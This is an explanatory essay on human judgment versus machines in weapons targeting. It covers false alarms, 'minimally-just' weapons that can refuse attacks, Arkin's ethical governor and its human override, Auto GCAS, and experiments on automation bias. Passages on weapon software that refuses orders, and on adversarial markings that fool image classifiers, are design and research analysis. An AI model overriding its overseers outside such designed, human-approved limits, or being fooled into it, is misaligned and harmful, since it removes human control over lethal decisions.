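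Petrov may have reduced a small chance of nuclear war, though he probably did not stop one that was about to begin. One estimate put the deaths on the first day of such a war at about 100 million. If his decision removed even a one-in-1,000 chance of those deaths, he saved 100,000 lives on average, as many as he would have saved by preventing a fairly large conventional war that was certain to happen.

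### Other refusals

Petrov believed that any of his colleagues would have reported an attack, because they were career soldiers trained to obey, while he had a civilian education. An incident from the mid-1970s suggests that he underrated them. A technical fault sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig, only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake.

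This is some of the best evidence for keeping people in such a system. Thirty copies of one program, given the same false order, would probably all have obeyed it or all have rejected it. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* warns that a fault shared by many autonomous weapons of one type could make them all fail at once. People differ in training, temperament and knowledge, so one person may catch a mistake that another misses. The same variety explains why one centre did obey, which would have been one too many if the order had been to attack.

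Soldiers have also held their fire with a possible target in front of them. The captain of USS *Sides* relied on context when he judged that the airliner the *Vincennes* shot down was no threat.

In November 1983, during a NATO exercise that simulated preparations for nuclear war, the American general Leonard Perroots learned that Soviet forces had gone on high nuclear alert. He chose not to respond, according to The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*. Soviet leaders might have mistaken a matching American alert for the start of the attack they feared.

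Mercy differs from context and doubt because the soldier may have identified the target perfectly. In an essay on the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell recalled that he was out sniping when an enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The law of war allowed Orwell to shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot and was thinking about getting back to his own trench, but said he held fire partly because of the trousers. They made him see the man as a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist".

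In a trial that counted wrongful attacks and missed targets, Orwell's decision would count as a missed target. The man he spared may have killed one of Orwell's comrades the next day, or nobody. Someone who thinks soldiers should be free to spare a lawful target therefore needs a reason other than accuracy, and a more accurate machine would not remove that reason.

### When every input agreed

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos describes a decision to fire that he had no reason to doubt. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong position. One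 Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

Together, the three inputs were weaker evidence than they seemed. The intercepts gave good reason to expect the enemy nearby, but they would have been the same whoever was moving at that spot. The same distance, smoke and expectations may have misled both the snipers and the machine gunners. Petrov's radar and visual checks, by contrast, gave him a chance to notice that the satellite warning was false.

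Ramos accepts that software which combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped him. It would have needed a source that disagreed with the others, such as accurate positions for all the friendly troops on the ridge. But he objects to letting a machine decide whether to kill. He argues that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, but that close combat on the ground requires judgment. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer intent from the surroundings and people's behavior, while a computer compares pixels with learned patterns. He thinks more data and computing power will not change this, because AI "structurally cannot replace" what a person does in close combat.

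That fairly describes a simple image classifier, but not the general-purpose models of late 2026. Given a picture of the child, the patrol's reports and an account of normal life in the village, such a model can set out and weigh the explanations Ramos lists, then suggest what to look for next. It can also explain why five missiles would be an odd way to start a nuclear war. Scharre noted in 2016 that a future general AI could in theory weigh the wider context and adapt to new situations, though he thought it might bring more serious dangers.

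If the model were right more often than platoon leaders in realistic trials, Ramos could still reply that it is only computing, but he would have to defend that reply as a principle about who may decide to kill rather than as a prediction about mistakes. His readiness to accept blame suggests a possible defence, since a machine can't answer to a commander, or to the wounded, for what it has done.

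His practical doubts are stronger than his claim about structure. Analysing a picture at leisure is much easier than choosing a target in seconds, through smoke, while the enemy is trying to deceive. A small weapon may have to rely on a weaker model if jamming cuts it off from a data centre. An enemy who found one weakness in a mass-produced system could exploit it in every unit. Good results on ordinary tests of reasoning do not show that a machine can overcome these problems. The problems are reasons to withhold the decision from today's machines until trials show that they have been solved, but they do not show that the limits are permanent.

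Ramos may also be too optimistic that sensors can easily tell targets apart in the sky. The *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, and Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets. The sky contains fewer objects than a street, but from a distance a radar operator may see only a moving dot with no transponder code.

### Why rescues go uncounted

Ramos's mistake left two wounded men and a radio call. If he had held fire, he might have remembered that hour as just another in a long battle. Investigators have nothing to examine after what Weick calls a "dynamic non-event." A soldier who decides that a man with a shovel is a farmer may never learn whether she was right.

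Armed forces also have reasons to hide the rescues they know about. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for mistakes in his logbook. He thought they gave him no reward because honouring him would have meant blaming the warning system's designers. The incident stayed secret until his former commander revealed it in the 1990s. By contrast, Reason's *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* describes organisations that praise and even reward people for reporting errors and close calls, so that others can learn from them.

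Famous cases alone can't establish how often people fail, because the rate also depends on cases that never became public. Suppose the public record contains ten rescues and one disaster. If there were no other cases, people failed once in 11 chances. If officers also quietly dismissed 9,989 other false alarms, people failed once in 10,000.

Stories about soldiers who held their fire also tend to omit cases where holding fire was a mistake, because people choose the stories after they know how the decisions turned out. A Soviet officer who dismissed every missile alarm out of laziness would have been right every time, because no American missiles were ever on their way to the Soviet Union. The captain of USS *Stark* also held fire, but the aircraft he had judged harmless attacked his ship.

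The mistaken alert order of the 1970s comes closer to giving a rate of correct decisions, because it includes the centre that obeyed. About 29 of 30 centres, or 97 per cent, made the right decision. But this was one event, and the centres may all have spotted the same obvious fault in the order. Their decisions therefore can't be treated as 30 independent tests, and an order that looked genuine might produce a different result.

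### The data that would give a rate

A proper count would include every occasion on which a crew seriously considered an attack, whether or not they fired. Before anyone knew the outcome, someone would need to record what the sensors detected, what any software recommended and what the crew decided. Investigators would then have to find out who had really been there, both for the attacks and for a random sample of decisions to hold fire. They could then divide the number of wrongful attacks and the number of missed targets by the number of chances to make each error.

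Drones make this more practical than it was in Orwell's war because they can keep filming a truck that nobody has attacked. Armed forces could also run targeting software on the same video without showing the crew its output. Investigators could then compare human and machine decisions in the same cases, including those in which a soldier held fire because of something she saw. They would need to record lawful acts of mercy separately, so that sparing someone like the man with the trousers did not count as failing to recognise him as a target.

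Nuclear attacks are too rare for this method to work. Testers would have to mix convincing attacks with convincing false alarms in exercises and see how often officers accepted each. The officers could not know which were which, and some might behave differently if they suspected a test. The testers would also have to keep their data out of the real warning network, where the radar commander's demonstration ended up in 1978.

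## Weapons that can refuse a human order

Designers could give a weapon the power to hold fire, which Petrov and Orwell both used. In 2005, Lambert and Scholz suggested that a missile might wait for a passenger train to clear a bridge. Scholz later developed a narrower version of the idea with Jai Galliott, an Australian military ethicist. Their *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018) proposes weapons that can refuse some attacks but cannot start any, an approach they call "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI.

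### A weapon that can only abort

People choose the target and send it to the weapon. As the weapon approaches, its software checks the target area for the known positions of hospitals, schools and religious sites, for protective symbols such as the red cross, and for signs of surrender, which might include radio beacons. If it detects any of these that the planners did not expect, it follows a fail-safe instruction instead of the order and does not look for another target.

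The rules cover only what is forbidden, and the software never assesses whether an attack is worth the harm. Galliott and Scholz see this as an advantage, because a simple rule leaves less room for a fatal error. This approach also keeps moral judgment closer to the people who pick the targets and write the list. Most states must review the legality of each new weapon under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and Galliott and Scholz suggest making protective software a recommended standard in those reviews.

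Such a weapon would miss many of the mistakes that Lewis studied. The girls cutting grass in Kunar carried no symbol and were not surrendering. The Kunduz hospital had no red cross on its roof, so the weapon would have needed the hospital's location. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* proposes software that would catch more mistakes. One program would compare new images of a target with those that planners used to estimate civilian harm, and flag extra vehicles beside a building. Another would detect when a drone crew had lost the vehicle they were following and started following a civilian one. These programs have to interpret a scene, which is harder than finding a symbol in it.

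A missile that aborts must also come down somewhere, so the fail-safe instruction needs a safe place to send it.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who suggested that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers, designed a more ambitious system for robots that find their own targets. His "ethical governor" is software that sits between the robot's controller, which proposes an attack, and its weapons. It lets the attack through only after four checks:

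1. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty for the mission.
2. The attack breaks no prohibition drawn from the laws of war or the rules of engagement.
3. The mission's orders require the attack. It is not enough that they allow it.
4. Some combination of weapon and release point would destroy the target without more damage to the surroundings than its military importance justifies.

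Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery is cultural property. The team modelled this scenario on a 2006 incident in which American forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. In another scenario, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected every release point that would damage either building and chose one that might kill the people in the taxi.

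A MinAI weapon would never make that choice, because it does not compare a convoy's importance with the lives of people in a taxi. The governor compared them using a table of acceptable damage for each of five levels of military importance. Arkin's team called the values hypothetical. They also assumed that sensors would one day tell lawful targets from civilians in the confusion of war, which the crews of the *Vincennes* and the Kunduz gunship failed to do.

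Galliott and Scholz call Arkin's governor the most advanced attempt at a "maximally-just" machine, or MaxAI, and give several reasons for aiming lower. Proportionality is hard to reduce to rules, and neural networks cannot easily explain their conclusions. A computer powerful enough for the job might not fit in a cheap weapon. Operators who leave hard decisions to the machine may also lose the ability to make them. General-purpose models have weakened the technical objections since 2018. But however much AI improves, MinAI has the advantage that it cannot cause an attack nobody ordered, whereas a robot with Arkin's governor fires at a target it has found for itself unless the governor blocks it.

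### Eight combinations of perception

In an appendix, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues list what happens when an operator and a MinAI weapon each perceive a target as protected or not. The last column of the table below adds an invented example in which operators order 1,000 attacks, 20 of them on protected targets. The weapon recognises 80 per cent of those 20 targets as protected and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the 980 lawful attacks.

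| Target is really | Operator perceives | Machine perceives | Result | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | Protected | Correct protection | No attack ordered |
| Protected | Protected | Not protected | Correct protection, because the human prevents the attack | No attack ordered |
| Protected | Not protected | Protected | Correct protection, because the machine prevents the attack | 16 |
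| Protected | Not protected | Not protected | Protection fails | 4 |
| Not protected | Protected | Protected | False protection, and the military objective is lost | No attack ordered |
| Not protected | Protected | Not protected | False protection, because the human prevents the attack | No attack ordered |
| Not protected | Not protected | Protected | False protection, because the machine prevents the attack | About 10 |
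| Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | The attack achieves its objective lawfully | About 970 |

The veto changes the result only when the machine identifies something as protected and the operator does not. In the example, it prevents 16 wrongful strikes, misses four and blocks about 10 lawful attacks, so about six in ten refusals are correct. The last row of the table is too optimistic, though, because a MinAI weapon does not check whether an attack is proportionate.

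The result depends heavily on how often operators are wrong. If only two of the 1,000 targets were protected, the same machine would avert one or two wrongful strikes and still refuse about 10 lawful attacks, so only about one refusal in seven would be right. The veto would then do more good than harm only if a wrongful strike is more than about six times as bad as a lost lawful attack. With 20 protected targets, the veto is worth having even if a wrongful strike is somewhat less bad than a lost attack. Some wrong refusals only delay an attack, because the commander can check the target and give the order again.

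The 80 per cent figure is probably too high, because the machine may make the same mistakes as the operator. If both rely on the same outdated map or false report, the machine might catch only 20 per cent of the wrongful strikes. Then 16 of the 20 would go ahead, and the machine would still refuse about 10 lawful attacks.

### Warnings from people on the ground

One remedy for shared bad data is to get information from people who know what the building is. Devitt and colleagues propose a network called PAUSE, through which hospitals, aid convoys and civilians could report their positions to armed forces and their weapons. Messages would follow a free standard called Whiteflag and go onto a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls or can secretly alter. People could also use the network to signal surrender from beyond visual range.

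Each armed force would decide how far to trust each sender. Software could give less weight to sources that had been wrong before. It could also group similar sources, so that 100 accounts run by one side would not count as 100 witnesses. The record would show who had received a warning and when, which would make it hard for an army to deny knowing that a building was a hospital.

The same warnings could help an attacker who wants to hit hospitals. Devitt and colleagues cite evidence that Russia and Syria deliberately attacked medical facilities. Whiteflag lets senders encrypt messages so only chosen parties can read them, but a hospital then has to decide which armies to trust. The network also wouldn't help a crew whose data link had failed, as happened on the gunship at Kunduz.

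By 2018 Whiteflag had reached level five of nine on a technical readiness scale, meaning it worked but still needed operational trials. Devitt and colleagues also describe a related system that the American aid agency USAID was developing in 2023, two years before the US government dismantled the agency.

### False symbols and camouflage

An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Using the emblem that way is perfidy, a violation of the law of war, but Galliott and Scholz accept that many fighters ignore the law. They argue that the symbol is conspicuous, so surveillance could pick out new ones and officers could ask the Red Cross whether they are genuine. Devitt and colleagues add that software could detect that a vehicle marked with a red cross has the silhouette of a tank, or that no aid organisation has reported a vehicle there.

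These checks would have to work well. In the example of 1,000 attacks, if the enemy put red crosses on a tenth of the lawful targets and the machine treated them all as genuine, wrong refusals would rise from about 10 to about 107, while wrongful strikes averted would stay at 16. Commanders would probably switch the software off, and the real hospitals would lose its protection.

Camouflage can also fool a machine without fooling people. Researchers put markings that looked like ordinary wear on stop signs, and an image classifier identified every sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. A similar trick might hide a real red cross from a weapon, or make the weapon detect one that people can't see. Galliott and Scholz cite a second team, which tested the same signs on software that first finds a sign in the whole scene and then classifies it. That software classified all of them correctly. The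 second team explained that the first team had cropped its pictures by hand, which a weapon in flight could not do.

The second result shows that one trick failed against one type of software. An army at war would have more time and money to find a trick that worked. Galliott and Scholz want governments to publish the code and training images so that researchers everywhere can find weaknesses and poorer countries can use the software. An enemy could also use the published material to practise against the software.

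They also argue that a target which jams or damages the weapon's seeker in self-defence is not behaving like a humanitarian site, so the protection is no longer needed. That doesn't follow if the jammer belongs to soldiers stationed next to a hospital.

### Overruling a refusal

Some refusals will be wrong, so commanders will want a way to overrule them. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a design that makes it much easier to stop an attack than to force one. One operator can stop the robot at once. Making it fire after the governor has refused requires coded approval from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must first read and tick off every rule that the attack appears to break. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities, and the people who approved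 it take full responsibility for the attack.

They justify the override with an argument from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who would allow leaders to break the laws of war only to prevent an "imminent catastrophe". But they say it may be wiser to leave the override out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

The design is also risky because a single override setting reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose an operator uses it to stop an attack, and a moment later the governor detects a hospital and withdraws permission. Taken literally, the logic would reverse that refusal too and allow the robot to fire, unless the system cleared the setting or required the second approval. The order to ready the Patriot launchers had a similar hidden effect in 2003.

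Galliott and Scholz place the human decision earlier, before launch. Their weapon reacts only to *unexpected* protected objects, so officers who have established that a red cross is false can mark it as expected. This gives them more time to check than they would have with a missile in flight. However, a commander who routinely marked symbols as expected would disable the protection, although investigators could discover this afterwards from the weapon's log.

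Frequent wrong refusals would also make overrides routine. If only one refusal in seven is right, an operator who overrides all of them will be correct six times out of seven and will cancel every benefit of the veto.

### Would a veto lead to more autonomy?

Software that prevents attacks on hospitals could increase acceptance of AI in weapons and so make it easier to introduce machines that choose whom to attack. In 2017 Australian AI researchers urged their prime minister to oppose weaponising AI, warning that machines would otherwise decide "who lives and dies". Galliott and Scholz interpret the wider campaign as seeking a complete ban on AI in weapons. They object that such a ban would block technology that could prevent attacks on hospitals now, because of fears about machines that may never exist.

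That is a good argument against a total ban but not against a narrower one, because a treaty could forbid machines from choosing targets and still allow, or even require, weapons that refuse to hit a hospital.

Devitt and colleagues take the spread of military AI as given and ask how to make the technology less harmful. They call protective software a safety net that takes nothing away from human decisions.

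But operators may check less carefully if they rely on the machine to catch their mistakes. In the example, the machine cuts wrongful strikes from 20 to four. If less careful operators ordered 100 wrongful strikes instead of 20, the machine would stop 80 and the other 20 would go ahead, as many as without it. The result would be the same if operators stayed just as careful but the technology let them attack five times as often.

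Athena AI, an Australian maker of targeting software, promises in a product sheet (2023) both a faster path from sensor to weapon and better compliance with the law. But the ICRC warns in its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) that new military technologies, including AI, often increase the risks to civilians. Galliott and Scholz have answered the charge that MinAI itself would choose whom to kill, but not the worry about how armies would behave once they had it. A government could reduce that risk by requiring the veto and separately limiting what else the software may do.

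### What had been built by 2026

By 2026, engineers had built and tested parts of the idea, but the public evidence does not show a weapon in service that refuses orders on its own. Arkin's governor ran in simulation. He told Hyman, a technology journalist, that he had handed in the project and that the Pentagon had given him "little or no feedback" on whether it would use the work.

Devitt and colleagues showed that existing image-recognition software could find red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. Two Australian firms, Cyborg Dynamics and Skyborne, also ran trials on recognising surrender. Their software labelled a person with a white flag, another with hands behind the head, and two people with raised hands who had moved away from a rifle. Devitt and colleagues published sample images from the trials but no error rates. They suggest that software could recognise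 surrender as a sequence in which someone drops a gun and then raises both hands.

Both firms later used Athena AI as a decision aid for operators. Wong's *Cyborg Dynamics Warfighter UGV development breaks cover* describes it on a ground vehicle, and Skyborne planned it for a ten-kilogram drone that fires 40-millimetre rounds. Athena's co-founder, Stephen Bornstein, says in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge* that the software allows a "wave-off" if a civilian enters the strike radius, though humans must still authorise attacks. He does not say whether the software stops the weapon itself or prompts a person to do so. He also says that Australian government scientists assessed Athena in an exercise with soldiers who direct air strikes, during which civilians and protected people changed roles. By his account, decisions were faster and more lawful, but he gives no figures.

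A simpler safeguard uses procedure instead of image recognition. Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), in *Case Study*, describe an experimental control system for uncrewed vehicles that requires its operator to complete nine steps, based on the law of armed conflict, before releasing a weapon. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States tried the system in a 2018 exercise. A checklist makes it harder to skip a step, but an operator who believes that a hospital is an enemy base could still complete all nine.

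Campaigners were still arguing for the basic idea in 2026. In *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems*, Nardacci (2026) argues that a military may be accountable under existing law if it leaves out surrender recognition when it is technically feasible. He adds that, as attacks speed up, a built-in safeguard may be the only one able to act in time.

### The system that takes over from fighter pilots

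Fighter aircraft already carry a system that overrides pilots, and its performance has been measured. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a jet that is about to hit the ground. In one case, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn that exerted more than eight times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The system rolled the aircraft upright and put it into a climb, and the pilot survived.

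Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, explains how it works. The computer predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does not, it rolls the wings level, pulls into a steep climb and then hands back control. The designers gave it three rules, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. It must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put them in danger.
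2. Do not interfere. Pilots must still be able to fly low, dogfight and attack ground targets.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions ranks last because pilots would not accept a system that kept pulling them out of safe manoeuvres. A similar ranking for a weapon's veto would favour keeping wrong refusals very rare, even if the weapon then failed to refuse some strikes on hospitals.

In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. That gives 95 per cent confidence that it fails in fewer than about one in 560 recoveries under similar conditions. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014. Soon afterwards it made its first save, pulling a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

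Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system has made 12 saves, all in F-16s, and saved 13 pilots. The Air Force had predicted that it would save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports three more saves in F-22s, including one in 2020 when a pilot became disoriented over Alaska. These tallies leave out crashes that the system failed to prevent and recoveries that were unnecessary. Each save is still fairly convincing, because the aircraft was seconds from the ground and the pilot had not pulled up.

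Auto GCAS has more power than a MinAI weapon because it steers the aircraft as well as interrupting the pilot. But its task is much easier, because mountains stay where the map shows them, nobody disguises them, and no pilot wants to hit one. A MinAI weapon has to recognise a hospital that may have opened last week, and the enemy benefits from confusing the weapon.

The system worked by the early 1990s, but the programme stalled because of a flawed analysis of accidents. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis counted accidents without accounting for the hours flown. Once he added the hours, he saw that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too late or were incapacitated, not from combat or mechanical failure. This finding helped persuade the Air Force to install the system. Advocates of a weapon veto do not yet have comparable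 figures for how many ordered attacks are wrongful, how many of those the software would stop and how many lawful attacks it would refuse.

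## Experiments on people who take a machine's advice about whether to fire

A decision aid leaves the final decision to a person, so the number of mistakes depends on both how good its advice is and how people treat it. An operator who always accepts the advice does no better than the machine would alone, and one who often rejects it may disregard good advice. Researchers have tried to measure both habits, mostly by having students and volunteers sort pictures on a screen.

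### Measuring the human share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, worked out a way to calculate how much of a joint decision comes from the person. Their 2018 paper, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, applies this method to a weapon that detects and classifies objects and leaves an operator to decide whether to engage them.

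The experiments start from signal detection theory, a standard account of how a person or machine tells two kinds of thing apart when their scores overlap, as the scores of targets and other vehicles do at a checkpoint. The theory describes whoever sorts them by two numbers, sensitivity and threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. Someone who draws the line halfway between the averages is right 69 per cent of the time with a sensitivity of 1 and 87 per cent of the time with a sensitivity of 2.3. The threshold is the score above which they call a vehicle a target, and it should depend on how common targets are and how bad each kind of error would be.

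An operator with a decision aid has her own evidence and the machine's label. She should require less evidence of her own before firing when the machine labels a vehicle a target, and more when it does not. The more reliable the machine, the further apart these two thresholds should be, until her own evidence hardly ever changes the decision.

Douer and Meyer measure what is left for her to decide with entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a foregone conclusion has none. If the probability of firing is *p*, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). The human share of responsibility is then

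share = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*)

where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the operator's decision for someone who has not seen the machine's label, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has.

Suppose a machine labels 500 of 1,000 vehicles as targets, and an officer follows its label nine times out of ten, whichever label it is. She fires at 450 of the vehicles labelled as targets and 50 of the others. An observer who has not seen the labels can only guess whether she will fire at a given vehicle, so the uncertainty is one bit. For an observer who has seen them, it falls to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. Her share is 47 per cent. Other habits give other shares:

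| What the officer does | Her share |
|---|---|
| Follows every label | 0% |
| Departs from the label once in 1,000 vehicles | About 1% |
| Departs from it once in 100 | 8% |
| Departs from it once in ten | 47% |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 100% |
| Does the opposite every time | 0% |

An officer who follows every label has no share of the initiative, because anyone who had seen the labels could have predicted all her decisions. She still presses the button 500 times, and a court might hold her answerable for each attack.

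The measure counts influence whether good or bad, so the officer in the table who tosses a coin gets the maximum score. An officer who examines every vehicle carefully and finds the machine right each time scores zero, even though she would have rejected a wrong label. The measure also averages over all decisions regardless of the stakes, so an officer who overruled the machine once in 1,000 vehicles, to save a hospital, would have a share of about 1 per cent.

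In Douer and Meyer's weapon example, one object in five is a target, and the operator and the machine use unrelated evidence, such as a camera image and a radio signature. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, her share of responsibility falls below 20 per cent, and at three times it is close to zero. If they are equally good, her share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are accurate and 60 to 80 per cent when both are poor, because a poor machine gives her little reason to change her mind.

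The operator's share rises if she and the machine's designers disagree about how bad each error is. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, her share was below 10 per cent when the two used similar thresholds but 40 to 50 per cent when the thresholds differed more than tenfold. An operator who considers a wrongful attack far worse than the designers did has good reason to refuse some of the machine's targets, however sensitive it is. The example treats a wrongful attack as only two-thirds as bad as a missed target, which is an odd choice for a weapon used near civilians. Other values led to the same conclusions as long as they were the same for the operator and the machine.

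The model gives the same share whether the operator must approve an attack or can only veto it. It assumes that she considers every object in time, so it leaves out the cases where approval and a veto differ most.

### A test with rectangles

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, checked the model against the behaviour of 60 students playing factory inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and the students had to judge whether it was intact or defective. Intact items were shorter on average, and 40 per cent of items were defective. A red or green square showed the machine's verdict. Each student judged 100 items with a machine that was right 69 per cent of the time and 100 with one that was right 87 per cent of the time. For half the students, intact and defective items overlapped in size so much that even a perfect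 judge of the rectangles would have had a sensitivity of only 1.

| Student's sensitivity | Machine's sensitivity | Sensitivity of the pair | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 2.1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted the students' share of the decision fairly well except when they had poor evidence and a good machine. They then kept 46 per cent of the decision when they should have kept 12 per cent, so student and machine together did worse than the machine alone. Their performance would still have counted as better than the ideal under a rule that measured human control by the size of the human share.

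When the student and the machine were both accurate, and equally so, the pair did better than either alone because they made different mistakes and each could correct some of the other's. This is the experiment's best evidence for keeping a person involved, and it depends on the person having evidence that the machine lacks. The third row is harder to interpret. The pair fell short of 2.3, but 2.3 was the most anyone could have got from the rectangles, and no student did the task unaided for comparison.

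The students learned after each item whether they had been right, so they could tell how good each machine was, but an officer who fires a missile at a building may never find out who was inside.

### Random advice about a drone strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments without that feedback. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, though they were not told its advice was random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to launch a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and the instructions warned that mistakes could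 kill children.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Correct before the advice | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

In the second experiment, people whom the robot contradicted ended up less accurate than chance. The robot disagreed half the time, so overall accuracy in the first experiment must have fallen from 72 per cent to about 63 per cent.

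Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time should defer to an independent adviser who is right more often, so changing one's mind was not foolish in itself. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, so most of them acted sensibly on a false belief. They had no way to correct that belief, and neither would a soldier given a decision aid without its error rates.

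Participants deferred selectively. Those who stuck to their answer had been 66 per cent confident in it on average, while those who changed it had been only about 49 per cent confident. They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". The robot's appearance mattered little. People deferred to a talking humanoid in 68 per cent of disagreements and to a bare text box in 65 per cent. Making a targeting program less conversational would therefore do little to stop operators from accepting its mistakes.

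Holbrook's team did not test a group that received advice from a person, so their results do not show whether people give way to machines in particular or to anyone who contradicts them when they are unsure.

### The public in nine countries and the cadets of West Point

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), an earlier survey, included that comparison. It tested 9,000 adults, using national samples from the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and city dwellers from China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. They then received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. Some were told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and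 others that it was still being tested.

People with a little experience of AI were more prone to automation bias, trusting it too much, than people with a lot. This pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Very few people knew much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 surveyed answered both quiz questions about it correctly.

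Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were of a similar age and had been to university. On aircraft that participants could have identified from the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI. (The raw figures, 3.9 and 9 per cent, are lower because they also count rounds in which the advice was right.)

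Neither group was much more likely to change an answer on an AI's advice than on a human analyst's. The difference was not statistically significant among the young civilians, but it was in the full survey of 9,000. Much of the apparent automation bias in this test may be a willingness to take advice from either source.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and concludes that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion is probably mistaken. Only about half of the AI's suggestions were correct, so people would have had to reject correct advice almost every time to reach 45 per cent of all rounds. The figure makes sense only if it includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

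Kahn and her colleagues suggest that the cadets did better because of their military education, which covers military technology and decision-making and, at West Point, includes some AI training for everyone. But the civilians took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The adjusted comparison allows for practice scores, but it shows no significant link between participants' knowledge of AI and falling for bad advice, which casts doubt on the theory that lessons about AI made the difference. The data do not establish what protected the cadets.

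The cadets' one clear weakness was that they changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, even though the researchers had made the "tested" advisers wrong just as often as the others. Giving more weight to a tested adviser would be right in a real headquarters, but officers who do so depend on the honesty of whoever says it was tested, which may be the company selling the software.

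People seem warier of a machine's advice when the question is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in a military dilemma, several participants objected to a robot giving advice at all. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another thought the machine useful for intelligence but not for advice. That distinction may offer less protection than it appears to, because an officer who would never let a program tell her that a strike is justified might still accept its label of "rocket launcher", and that label may determine whether she approves the strike.

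### The US Air Force's exercises

The US Air Force has tested newer software on serving personnel in a series of exercises called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In these two-week events, companies write software alongside the battle managers who will use it. The tasks have included identifying objects, choosing a weapon for a known target and drawing up a plan.

In the first experiment, in April 2025, crews worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software, according to ExecutiveGov. If every crew used the software second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

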